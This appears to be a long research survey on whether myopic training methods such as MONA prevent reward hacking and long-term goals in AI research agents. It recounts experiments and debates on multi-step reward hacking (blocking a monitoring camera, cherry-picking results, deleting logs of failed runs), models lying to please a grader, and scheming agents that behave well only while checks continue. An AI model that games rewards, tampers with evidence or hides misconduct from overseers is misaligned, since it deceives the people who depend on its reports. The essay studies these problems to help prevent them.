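Filan's more basic doubt was that a trivial test can be correct, so the MONA agent could have written ten of them in step 1 without losing anything. Lindner answered that the grading model probably scored broader tests higher without being told to, and that Gemini didn't tend to write trivial ones anyway. The team had not tried a version that rewarded correctness alone, so part of the good result may come from how the grader scored tests and how Gemini already tended to write them. Lindner considers the grader a fair stand-in for a person who finds ten identical tests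 odd without knowing what is wrong with them, like the overseer who gave the large processor request 0.6.

In another two-step task, deciding on loan applications, ordinary training led the agent to rely on information it was supposed to ignore, but training with MONA did not. An experiment in which two agents bid against each other in auctions was inconclusive because the agents under ordinary training never settled into the collusion that MONA was meant to prevent.

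### Hacking appears as the horizon grows

Two steps are too few to show what happens in between, so Farquhar and colleagues also used a grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole in one corner, and is supposed to push only one box into the hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and score twice.

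Blocking the camera earns no immediate reward, so, like the oversized request, it is useful only as preparation. For the approval score, the researchers first computed a well-behaved policy that delivers one box and stops. They then set the approval for each move to the reward this policy could expect to collect from the resulting position. Because this policy never delivers a second box, it gains nothing from a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

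They then varied the optimisation horizon, the number of moves over which the algorithm added up rewards, from one to 50. With a horizon of one move, which is MONA, the agent delivered one box as intended. As the horizon grew, the agent began to block the camera from some starting positions, and with a long enough horizon it always did so. Lindner said in the interview that the behaviour changes when the horizon is long enough to cover both the preparation and the resulting reward.

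The agent could still do the task without hacking when the researchers added random errors to the approval score. It needed a longer horizon to manage the task at all, but a range of horizons remained safe, which Lindner recalled as roughly five to 15 moves. The safe range also widened when the camera took two or three boxes to block. A laboratory would not normally know how many steps the shortest hack in its own research takes, so it would have to guess cautiously.

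Another test started with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed the habit in about as many training steps as an untrained agent needed to learn the proper behaviour. So MONA can both keep an agent from discovering a multi-step hack and weaken the habit once it exists.

This is fairly good evidence for the premise about myopic reward, but the overseer in the grid world was unusually reliable. The researchers built the approval score from a policy they had trained on the true aim, which a research laboratory can't do. Lindner also called random errors fairly benign. An overseer with a consistent bias, such as a preference for large experiments, might reward preparation for a hack every time.

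### When outcomes leak into the approval score

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to make approval more accurate by simulating what happens next. After each first step the agent took, a frozen copy of the model finished the episode, and the final score became the approval for that step. The hacking came back, even though the algorithm was still myopic.

The simulation had turned the approval score into an outcome reward. The agent could no longer benefit from cooperating with its later self, but it quickly learned to benefit from steering the frozen model instead. In the processor example, a frozen model would inherit 16 processors in step 2. It might well use the spare ones to repeat the final comparison and report the best run, which would earn the oversized request a high approval score.

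The paper ranks six ways to construct the approval score, from roughly the safest to the least safe. Applied to the processor request, they would work out like this:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval score | When the request for 16 processors scores well |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the experiment themselves | If the overseer would have used the extra processors |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on | If the overseer can see a good use for them |
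| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | If the predictor expects a high final score, perhaps from cherry-picking |
| Finishes the experiment, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the final score | If the extra processors lead the overseer to a higher score, even by an unnoticed error |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | If the agent's trick works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | If the trick works, exactly as in ordinary training |

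Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method will often be the right one, and they used it in their main experiments with language models. The methods further down the list are attractive for research because a programme can compute the final training loss automatically, while careful prediction takes an expert's time. A laboratory that switched to them to save effort would keep the short steps but lose most of the protection.

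Outcomes can influence the reward even when the overseer predicts honestly. Filan drew on an argument by Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, that an overseer who imagines the future can be fooled by what they imagine. Filan reasoned that an overseer who does not notice that a step prepares for a hack has no reason to reward it, and one who understands the hack will reject it. The problem arises when the overseer correctly foresees the high score but not the dishonest way of getting it. Lindner agreed that this case would defeat MONA, though he thought it less likely than the other two.

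Filan's example was an agent that sets up another optimiser, such as a computer program, whose workings the overseer can't follow. The overseer approves because they know the program will raise the measure it optimises, which in effect rewards the outcome in advance. Lindner accepted the point and had no general solution. The example matters a great deal for AI research because most of the work consists of launching optimisers. When an agent starts an automated search over 500 network designs, the overseer can predict that the measured loss will fall, but it is much harder to predict whether the winning design learns better or has exploited a flaw in the measurement.

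### Hacks that fit inside one step

Farquhar and colleagues call a hack multi-step if the high return requires at least two of its steps and neither is enough without the other. The oversized request followed by the cherry-picked result meets this definition. MONA does not prevent single-step hacks, which need only one action, such as telling a user what they want to hear.

In the test-writing experiment, some agents wrote programs that listed every test input and its required answer instead of solving the problem. This shortcut needs no preparation in step 1, and the researchers dealt with it using the penalty for long programs.

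They regard single-step hacks as the easier problem, because an agent has fewer options within one action and cannot first move into a situation that no human understands. Whether this holds depends on how much an agent can do in one step. In the earlier calculation, half an hour of preparation was enough to get into equipment the agent was not authorised to use. If a step lasts eight hours, the break-in and most of its benefits fall within it, and the score for that step may reinforce the whole sequence.

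Lindner suggested choosing the longest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people could not undo. For a research agent, he imagined judging whether its approach was sound after an hour of work, rather than judging the result after a day. Shorter steps require more assessments. If each of the laboratory's 200 experiments had eight steps and each step took ten minutes to assess, an overseer would need about 267 hours to assess a single pass through the programme, and reinforcement learning normally needs many attempts at each task. Another model could do most of the scoring, but the agent could then exploit that model's mistakes.

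In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, one reader worried that agents would learn to impress such overseers without getting anything done. The reply was that a fairly weak agent would more likely be inefficient than useless, since an overseer who wrongly approved one click could still reward the agent for going back. The reply also recommended showing the overseer the actual state after each action, which would catch many simple errors. With a research agent, the overseer might check that a training script has started properly without waiting for the finished model.

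### Surprising results and surprising methods

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a strategy, even a good one, if no overseer can see its value. The paper's example is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

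Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought the example overstated the loss. Lee did not dismiss the move when he saw it, and commentators partly understood it once it was on the board. Other discoveries by Go programs, especially in the opening, only make sense to people after looking about ten moves ahead. Filan proposed training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval score, to see how far it could surpass the amateur.

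If the approval score equals the return that an expert would get by taking over after the agent's action, and training works perfectly, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert by the measured reward. Unlike an imitator, it picks the best available action at every step, including actions the expert would not have thought of. Similarly, Lindner often recognises a student's research proposal as excellent when he would not have come up with it. He claims only that MONA might be good enough for tasks such as automating safety research, not that it would match the best that outcome rewards could achieve.

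Research also differs from Go because an overseer can value an experiment without knowing how it will turn out. Suppose two explanations for a failed training run predict different error curves. An experiment that distinguishes between them deserves a high score whichever explanation is correct, so approval reward need not discourage surprising results. It may even make fabrication less likely, since an agent rewarded for striking findings has a reason to fabricate them. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers select data or stop collecting it at a convenient moment to get a statistically significant result. Rewarding significance gives an agent the same incentive, while rewarding only compliance with a plan registered in advance may restrict the agent too much for it to discover anything.

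Overseers are more likely to undervalue surprising methods. For example, an odd arrangement of network layers might have a 5% chance of cutting training costs by 40%, while a small change to the warmup schedule reliably cuts them by 1%. The odd design would save 2% on average, so outcome rewards over enough attempts would favour it. But an overseer who gives it only a 1% chance of working will expect it to save 0.4%, and training will steer the agent towards warmup schedules.

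The paper allows the agent to argue for the odd design before the overseer scores it, but warns that this makes single-step hacking more likely. The overseer can also learn from past experiments and score the next proposal differently. But an overseer who learns that big processor requests tend to come before good results, without learning why, will start to approve the requests that made cherry-picking possible.

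In the laboratory's search for cheaper training, this loss seems tolerable for most of the 200 experiments because they test changes that a specialist can assess beforehand. It would matter more in a programme that relied mainly on an idea that specialists currently consider wrong.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A laboratory can recover some of the lost performance with an intermediate version called M-step myopia. An action gets credit for the immediate rewards up to M steps later, and an approval score covers what follows:

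rₜᴵ + γrᴵₜ₊₁ + … (up to step t + M) + approval for the position reached afterwards

Unlike ordinary discounting, this keeps most of the weight on nearby rewards and puts no weight on anything beyond the limit. For a research programme, the limit could fall at the end of each experiment. The agent would then learn by trial and error how to run a single experiment well, but would depend on the overseer's judgement for anything that only helps later experiments.

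The limit M has to be shorter than the shortest hack, which may not be the one the developer has in mind. In the processor example, the result in step 5 reinforces the request in step 1 if M = 4, but not if M = 3. But if the agent can also book processors in step 2, the result reinforces an oversized request made then even if M = 3, because step 5 is only three steps later.

A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance, either. Farquhar and colleagues give a small counterexample with two paths. As Lindner recalled it, one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and the other gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that considers only the next reward takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that adds up two rewards compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. An agent that counts all three takes the first path again. Similarly, a short-sighted agent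 can prepare for a long hack by accident if the preparation itself scores well. Because of cases like these, the team found no assumptions they were happy with that would give a strong general guarantee. They still think an agent finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than training that searches for one.

### Follow-up work and use by developers

There is still little independent evidence. In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, repackaged the Camera Dropbox code and confirmed the original contrast between ordinary training and MONA. Heath used data the DeepMind team had released and did not rerun the full experiment. In those data, ordinary training with a neural network ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

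Heath's new contribution was to replace the near-perfect approval score with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to a hack, and the difference between the estimates became the reward. None of the agents trained this way fell back into heavy hacking. The best one did not hack at all, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

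The training runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. It suggests that an approval score good enough to teach the task may be hard to obtain, and a score for real research would have to cover far more than a four-by-four board.

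Lindner told Filan that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly use to make chatbots helpful, usually optimises a single response at a time and so is "kind of MONA already". MONA would differ from ordinary training in agents that act over many steps, where a developer has to decide whether later results should reinforce earlier actions.

Neither the DeepMind team nor Heath reports that any developer trains research agents with MONA. In early 2025, the team advised against using it on the systems of the time, because it lowers the measured reward and their reward hacking was mild enough to detect and fix. According to the blog post's discussion, the core team had moved on to other work, and Lindner said in June 2025 that realistic demonstrations were still missing. Developers may use something similar without announcing it, since they keep parts of their training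 procedures secret, including some details of the MONA experiments.

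## Whether short training episodes produce only short-term goals

MONA controls which actions training reinforces, but it does not directly control which goals the trained agent ends up with. The third premise is that agents rewarded over short periods do not acquire longer-term goals in some other way.

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the MONA blog post and heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, defended something close to this premise in an interview published by 80,000 Hours in June 2026. He accepts that it would be easy for developers to accidentally train an AI system to deceive people, because their feedback is sometimes wrong. But he expects them to run reinforcement learning over maybe "a week or a month at most", not a year. So by default he predicts an agent that takes every opportunity to get a high score at the end of that period, and he thinks taking over the world would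 only make sense for a much longer-term goal.

The show notes give a firmer version, in which developers run reinforcement learning "for now" over a week at most. The difference between a week and a month matters for offences smaller than taking over the world. In the earlier break-even example, an undetected break-in gains an agent about 38 hours of progress with a one-week goal horizon and about 176 hours with a 30-day horizon. Even if Shah is right about world takeover, an agent trained on month-long episodes would still have a reason to take another team's processors.

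Shah's figures concern the reward horizon, which is how long after an action a reward could still reinforce it. OpenAI wrote in July that its long-running models may act autonomously for days or even weeks, but the reward horizon can't be inferred from the length of a run.

He also presents his prediction only as a default. An agent that learned to deceive on short tasks might also deceive on long ones, and he knows of no argument that rules this out.

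### When an episode is longer than it looks

Developers can misjudge the reward horizon, as Joe Carlsmith discusses in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. He distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as a game of chess, from the incentivised episode, the period over which training directly pressures a model to care about the consequences of an action.

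His example is an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, training should teach it to take the point. Krueger and colleagues tried this with simple agents in 2020. Under a basic policy-gradient method, which directly makes rewarded actions more likely, the agents learned to take the point. Under Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, some agents learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored rewards from later days. This can happen when an agent usually repeats its previous action. It then gives mostly on days after it gave, when it also receives 10 points, so the algorithm counts those points toward the value of giving.

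A laboratory could create a similar incentive by choosing among agents. Suppose it runs several copies through all 200 experiments and keeps the one that scores best on the last. This favours a copy that spent experiment 40 building tools for later, even though each experiment is scored separately. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to have a weaker effect than the direct adjustments made in training, depending on the details.

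Some researchers extend the reward horizon on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) presents LaMer, which gives a language agent several consecutive episodes at a task and credits actions in early ones with the results of later ones:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ + γg₀⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ + γ²g₀⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾ + … (up to the last episode)

Here gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ is the return from step t to the end of episode n, g₀ is the whole return of a later episode, and γ is a discount between episodes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent has two attempts at an experiment. If it plays safe and scores 0.6 both times, its first action is credited with 1.14. If it explores, scoring 0.4 and then 0.9, its first action is credited with 1.21. Training therefore favours exploring, which is the purpose of the method. With three eight-hour attempts, the reward horizon would be 24 hours, even if the laboratory called each attempt a separate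 episode.

### Goals without a deadline

A trained agent may care about what happens after the reward horizon, even if the laboratory has measured that horizon correctly. Carlsmith calls this a beyond-episode goal. For example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time. It can earn the same reward as a model that wants coins only within the ten minutes, provided that it rarely has to choose between coins now and coins later.

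Carlsmith's reason to expect goals that outlast a training episode is that goals do not come with time limits by default. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes. In the laboratory, the agent's aim in experiment 40 might be to find out whether a longer warmup makes training cheaper, with no reference to the eight-hour limit. If time runs out before the answer is clear, the agent could still advance its goal by getting another run.

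A model may also learn a time limit in the wrong units. An agent trained on eight-hour experiments could learn that it has about 300 commands to work with. If it later has to wait two days for a training job between commands 150 and 151, its plans will reach far beyond eight hours.

The main counterargument is that training never directly rewards a beyond-episode goal and penalises it whenever it lowers the score. Carlsmith imagines the maths model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. Similarly, an agent that spent the last two hours of experiment 40 cleaning data for experiment 41 would hand in a weaker result, and training would discourage this. But an agent with the same long-term goal that saw no useful way to help experiment 41 would score just as well as if it lacked the goal. Training should therefore weaken long-term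 goals that often lower the agent's score, but it may leave others in place.

Training might even lengthen a goal. Suppose the agent understands that it is in training and has a short-lived curiosity that distracts it from its task. If it instead cared about satisfying its curiosity over many years, it would have a reason to do well now, so that training would not change that goal. Its score would then rise, and training favours changes that raise the score. But training works by tiny adjustments, each of which normally has to improve the score, and stretching the agent's curiosity from eight hours to nine gives it no new reason to do well. Carlsmith compares the process to slightly changing the strength of the connections in a man's brain to turn him from someone who mainly wants to spend the evening with his family into someone devoted to the distant future. He doubts that training would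 lengthen a goal this way but does not rule it out, because training often finds improvements that people would not expect.

His summary of the report, *New report*, adds that a scheming model has to do extra reasoning, such as checking for chances to escape, which may lower its performance. Any such loss would be larger in short episodes with tight limits on computation.

Carlsmith thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals at least somewhat more likely, because a model trained on them gets more practice thinking about distant consequences. He still regards a month as very different from the far future, since no training process can penalise a model for ignoring what happens in the year five trillion.

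### Goals from text, instructions and overseers

Before reinforcement learning, language models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI systems with long-term plans. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a few years ago researchers liked the idea of adding more AI safety papers to this text, so that models could help with safety research. He said opinion has since shifted towards filtering such papers out, partly because a model could learn the persona of a malicious AI from them. Poor later training or a badly chosen prompt might then lead the model to adopt that persona. He finds most recorded examples of scheming unpersuasive, in part because some look like a model playing an incompetent villain from science fiction. But a model playing a villain can still do damage if it has access to the laboratory's processors, and the length of its training episodes does not limit how far ahead the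 character plans.

An instruction is a much more ordinary source of long-term goals. If the prompt for experiment 40 mentions that the programme must make training 40% cheaper within six months, the agent may adopt that aim. Training on eight-hour tasks could even encourage this, because it rewards agents for working towards whatever aim the user has stated. Carlsmith expects that developers may pursue long-term goals mainly in this way, by building agents out of trained models without training them on whether they reach those goals. Such agents would not be schemers in his sense, though he thinks they could behave like schemers. The laboratory at least knows what the instructed goal is and can leave it out of the prompt.

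Overseers can also train an agent to have a long-term goal using short episodes. A company that wants an AI system to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year before each reward, so it may reward actions that its assessors think are likely to lead to high profits. The model might learn only to impress the assessors. But Carlsmith thinks that if they judge well and are hard to manipulate, it could also learn to pursue profit itself, a goal that extends well beyond the episode. The model's planning horizon would depend on how far ahead the assessors considered the effects of its actions.

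If the laboratory instead asked overseers to score each experiment by its likely contribution to the six-month target, it would encourage the agent to care about that target, even with a reward horizon of one step. MONA's approval reward is similar, although it covers only the rest of the episode. The scores also might not distinguish an agent that wants cheaper training from one that wants the programme to continue, because both would propose promising follow-up experiments.

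Developers would not want to train agents to ignore the future completely, either. Carlsmith notes that a model trained to be harmless should refuse to help build a bomb even if it will not go off for ten years. The laboratory would also want its agent to leave a shared dataset alone even if nobody needs it until next week. Avoiding such delayed harm doesn't require the agent to steer the programme towards a particular result.

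### Ngo's objection to myopic reward

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes no inherent difference to whether an agent plans ahead. Suppose M(s, a) is the approval an overseer gives for taking action a in situation s. Ngo showed that there is always an ordinary reward function for which M is the best achievable return:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is the highest approval available there. Suppose γ is 0.9. If an action has an approval of 0.7 and leads to a situation where the best action has an approval of 0.6, the constructed reward is 0.7 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.16. An agent that adds up discounted rewards over time counts this 0.16 plus the 0.54 it can still collect, which gives 0.7 again. The same calculation works for every action, so this agent prefers the same actions as one that considers only the approval of its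 next action.

If planning helps the ordinary agent, it also helps the myopically trained one. An agent that wants approval for its choice of experiment 41 has to predict where that choice will lead, because the overseer's score depends on it. This is a good reason not to expect myopic training to produce short-sighted thinking. The equivalence is weaker evidence about goals, because an agent can think six months ahead in order to win approval now. The constructed reward also depends on the action itself, and rewards for outcomes alone can't reproduce every approval function.

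Ngo grants that ordinary and myopic training create different incentives if the agent can tamper with its rewards. An ordinary agent then has a reason to seek out situations where it can tamper, while a myopic agent has a reason to tamper only when it is already in one. He thinks an agent is unlikely to tamper with the training code unless it already intends to, and worries more that it will manipulate the overseer. In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda for AI. To judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, including the propaganda, and may be persuaded by it. An overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail may not be able to reward good long-term plans either.

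In his reply to Ngo, Shah agreed that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce myopic thinking, but he defended it on other grounds. A small mistake in an outcome reward can make a disastrous strategy score best, whereas under myopic training an overseer would have to approve the disastrous steps. He mentioned a well-known AI that played a boat-racing game by going round in circles to collect points, which nobody watching would have approved.

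Ngo and Shah disagree mostly about how overseers judge an agent's actions. Ngo expects that overseers will have to predict outcomes for any ambitious task, which brings back the problems of outcome rewards. Shah thinks overseers can judge in other ways, particularly if they are more capable than the agent. Shah's view seems reasonable for a choice between warmup schedules, but Ngo's seems closer to the truth for a research direction that only makes sense because of where it might lead.

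### Tampering that comes to light later

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how a developer who only wants short-term work could end up selecting for long-term goals. He was replying to *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay in which Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI systems with long-term goals will not have a decisive advantage over people who use short-term ones. In the laboratory, his mechanism would work like this:

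1. The laboratory scores each eight-hour experiment by its measured result, because running the code is more informative than reading it.
2. Some agents raise their scores by tampering, for example by deleting the log of a failed run. Training reinforces this.
3. Three weeks later, someone repeats the experiments and finds that the results were false.
4. The laboratory labels these cases as bad behaviour and trains against them.
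5. The agent stops tampering, or it stops tampering in ways that people would discover within three weeks.

The second possibility in the last step requires an agent that cares about what people will find out long after the experiment ends. The laboratory has also lengthened its reward horizon, because consequences three weeks later now affect training, even though it may still call eight hours an episode. If it finds subtler tampering after three months and trains against that too, the horizon grows again.

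The same selection can happen without retraining on the incidents. Take 1,000 candidate agents, with numbers invented for illustration. Of these, 900 want only a high score on the current experiment and tamper whenever it helps, 50 are honest, and 50 have a long-term goal and behave well because they expect checks. If each audit catches and removes 90% of the tamperers, the groups change as follows:

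| | Short-term tamperers | Honest agents | Agents with a long-term goal | Share with a long-term goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 50 | 50 | 5% |
| After one audit | 90 | 50 | 50 | 26% |
| After two audits | 9 | 50 | 50 | 46% |

Tampering becomes rare, so the audits appear to work, but they don't change the ratio of honest agents to agents that are merely patient. Real training usually adjusts one model rather than choosing among a thousand, so the initial proportions matter less than which of the two dispositions training reaches more easily. Nobody knows which one that is for current models. Christiano put the chance of a significant problem of this kind at about 40% if developers kept using roughly the same techniques, and called the number a wild guess.

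Edelman, who had written the essay with Barak, replied to Christiano in the thread, speaking only for himself. In this reply, collected in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, he objected that the mechanism requires companies to ignore the danger Christiano describes. Companies might ignore it because everything seems to be going well, but then the agents would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly. Competition might instead force companies to carry on despite the danger, but Edelman also doubted this as long as tampering hurt the companies' profits.

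Edelman thought the disagreement might be about who suffers the harm. Burning fossil fuels harms almost entirely people other than the emitter, so emitters have little reason to stop. He expected an untrustworthy AI system to be more like an untrustworthy employee, who harms the employer and so gives the employer a reason to take precautions. Another commenter, leogao, replied that the most important harms would fall on society, because it will be much easier to make an AI system look safe than to make it safe.

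In the example, Edelman is right that the laboratory bears the loss. If the result of experiment 40 is false, the laboratory may waste the next 20 experiments building on it, so it has good reason to investigate. But Christiano pointed out in the thread that developers can use more training to quickly fix any problem common enough to hurt profits. That fix is step 4. The laboratory's losses therefore make it likely to respond to the tampering, but not necessarily in a way that makes the agent honest. To avoid the mechanism, the laboratory could respond to a late discovery by repairing the scoring method or blocking access to the logs, while keeping the incident itself out of training.

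### Experiments on goals and distance

Recent experiments offer some support for the first half of Shah's prediction, that training produces agents that seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares an early and a late version of a model from the reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3, neither of which had safety training. The researchers trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded task completion and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The late version appeared to lie more when it believed that the grader rewarded task completion, which suggests that it had learned to do whatever it thought would earn reward. The evidence is tentative because both sets of documents reduced lying below its original level, probably by making honesty more prominent.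 The researchers expect reward-seeking to increase in future models, but their comparison does not show how far ahead the model looked for reward.

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies whether agents trained to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. It proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent can do this if it chooses the same action whether it is given the final destination or a suitable waypoint on the route. It also finds some training methods that produce this generalisation in practice.

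The effect is not automatic. In the maze experiments of *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026), generating extra short-range examples did not help agents reach distant goals, but another way of generating examples did. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that training on more distant goals made agents trained by imitation clearly worse at reaching nearby ones. The decline was smaller with reinforcement learning, and its size depended on the training objective.

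In all three studies, the experimenters supplied the goal. If similar results hold for language models, an agent trained on eight-hour experiments might learn to run a six-month programme without having trained on one. That would remove one practical obstacle to long-term plans, since an agent gains little from wanting to carry out a six-month plan if it can't. But it would not show that the agent had acquired a six-month goal of its own.

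### Telling the possibilities apart

To find out what its agents aim at, the laboratory would have to create situations in which different goals lead to different choices. One option is to let the agent give up part of its score for experiment 40 to help experiment 41. Another is to borrow the method of invented documents. Some copies of the agent would learn that all checks end with the experiment, and others that checks continue for three weeks. Both groups would then get a chance to tamper with a log, and the score for experiment 40 would be final before any later check.

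| What the agent aims at | Gives up score to help experiment 41 | Tampers if checks end with the experiment | Tampers if checks continue for three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score for experiment 40 | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sound result for experiment 40 | No | No | No |
| The six-month target in its instructions | Yes, but not if the instructions leave the target out | Only if a false result helps the programme | Less often |
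| A hidden long-term goal of its own | Not if it expects the choice to affect training | Yes, if tampering helps its goal | No |

Shah's default prediction corresponds to the agent that tampers in both groups, while Christiano's mechanism would produce one that tampers only when it believes the checks are over. The trade alone could not distinguish the two agents, because an agent with a hidden goal may refuse the trade for the same reason that it behaves well in training.

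Carlsmith therefore recommends offering such trades early, before a model understands that it is in training, and training against sacrificing present reward. Agents built on today's language models may already be past that stage when they run their first experiment, because they have read about how developers train and test AI systems. The comparison between the two groups is then reliable only to the extent that the agents believe the documents. An agent that suspects a test would leave the log alone in both groups, just as an honest agent would.

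## Splitting a research programme into bounded subtasks

The remaining premise is that laboratories can do useful research in short, separately rewarded pieces without a long-term goal reappearing when the pieces are combined. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) gave an early defence of this idea, arguing that highly capable AI need not be a single agent with far-reaching goals. It could instead be a collection of AI services, each of which performs a task within limited time and resources. Some of these services would do research and development, including building new services.

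### Research as a collection of tasks

Drexler accepts that many goals give an agent a reason to acquire resources and preserve itself, but only if those goals have no fixed limit in scope and time. The goal of Google's translation system is only to translate the sentence it is given, and a far more intelligent system could have the same limited goal. Either system would waste effort by gathering resources for later. If developers also penalise resource use and side effects, he expects more optimisation to make a system narrower, much as optimising a car for racing leaves it unable to carry a load of passengers.

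Drexler applies this to medical research. The AI researcher Nate Soares had imagined a superintelligent system told to cure cancer, which might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler replies that medical research consists of many tasks. People develop techniques, run experiments, compare proposals, allocate money and manage projects, and he thinks different AI systems could take over all of these jobs. People would still oversee investments, experiments on living subjects and clinical use, partly because the law requires it.

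Management is the most questionable item on that list. Drexler says that choosing systems for a job, supplying them with resources and monitoring their work are also bounded tasks. Each decision is bounded when taken separately, but the laboratory's coordinator still has to choose experiment 41 with the six-month target in mind.

Drexler does not claim that dividing the work makes it safe. He sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that linked services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He also expects a system of services to drift towards self-preservation and resource acquisition, as an economy does, because useful software tends to stay in use and attract more computing power, even without planning to. He calls such tendencies tropisms, borrowing biologists' word for a plant's growth towards light. A promising line of experiments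 would gain processors in the same way.

### Judging a piece of work on its own

To reward pieces of research separately, a laboratory must be able to score each piece when it is finished. Barak and Edelman think scientific work is well suited to this. People can evaluate a paper, a program or a bridge design on its own merits, but they can't assess a company's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Engineers can test a bridge design's stability before anyone builds it, even though the bridge has to stand for decades.

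Barak and Edelman call a goal long-term only if it requires planning on a scale similar to taking over the world. They would count planning a company's next decade as long-term and picking shares to hold for a week as short-term. A six-month research programme falls somewhere between these. Even if they are right that short-term systems won't try to take over the world, the laboratory's agent could still hoard processors for four months.

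A reader of their essay objected that science depends on long programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined how one might prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but it was far from obvious that the outline would be useful until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. A referee can check a paper in such a programme for errors without knowing whether the approach will succeed. Similarly, experiment 40 can be sound and still lead nowhere. If the laboratory rewards only soundness, its agents will do careful work, but something else has to set the programme's direction.

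### A billion dollars from a short-sighted adviser

Carlsmith describes how short-term rewards could provide that direction. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. They ask an AI system for a plan, and then for new steps as circumstances change. The system can find a plan that works, but it pursues only the reward for its latest suggestion, and it can't seize control of the rewards. If the person can recognise good steps, the system's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead to a billion dollars.

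The system has to think a year ahead to judge which suggestions are good, but it gains nothing from still running when the money arrives. Carlsmith suggests that it may be best to think of the system as a series of separate agents, each concerned with a very short period.

The example works only if recognising a good step is easier than producing one. Suppose 5% of the experiments an agent might propose would bring the laboratory closer to its target. An overseer approves 90% of these, but also 10% of the others. About 32% of the approved experiments are then useful, over six times the share among all proposals. If the overseer approves only 1% of the useless ones, the share rises to 83%. These figures assume that the agent doesn't exploit the overseer's mistakes. If training rewards approval, the agent may learn which useless experiments look convincing, and the share will fall.

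Carlsmith himself lists four doubts. One is that some tasks may be so difficult that people can't recognise a good step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, gives the example of building controllable nanotechnology. Carlsmith notes that if the system persuades people to reward plans that don't work, it will produce attractive but useless plans, not plans for an AI takeover. In the laboratory, the agents would waste part of the budget, but they would still have no long-term goal of their own.

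Developers may also lack enough control over the goals that training produces to build a system that cares only about the short term. Splitting up the work does not solve this problem of beyond-episode goals.

Carlsmith agrees that people could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term planner into a dangerous long-term one. Yudkowsky has described such a planner as one line of code away from being dangerous, because someone could add a command around it. Carlsmith replies that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, and that a tool with dangerous uses doesn't raise all the problems of a system with dangerous goals. In research, however, the extra code may be ordinary automation. A script that prompts the planner for the next experiment, runs it and includes the result in the next prompt would save a laboratory a lot of time, so someone could write it without any bad intentions.

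Carlsmith's remaining doubt is about competition, since an agent trained directly on long-term results might do better than short-term systems working on subtasks. He still thinks short-term systems could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as running short experiments, finding bugs and writing papers under supervision. But he thinks people may well train systems with long-term goals anyway.

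### Where the six-month aim goes

The laboratory could divide its programme like this:

| Subtask | What the agent hands over | How the laboratory can judge it straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Define the target | A precise specification of "cheaper training" | Researchers compare it with what they want |
| Run one experiment | Measured loss and cost | Another agent reruns the code |
| Look for errors | A list of flaws | Researchers check each flaw, but can't easily tell whether the list is complete |
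| Choose the next experiment | One proposal, with reasons | An expert estimates how useful it will be |
| Allocate processors | A schedule for the week | A manager compares it with the budget |
| Combine the results | One recipe for training a model | The laboratory trains a model with it |

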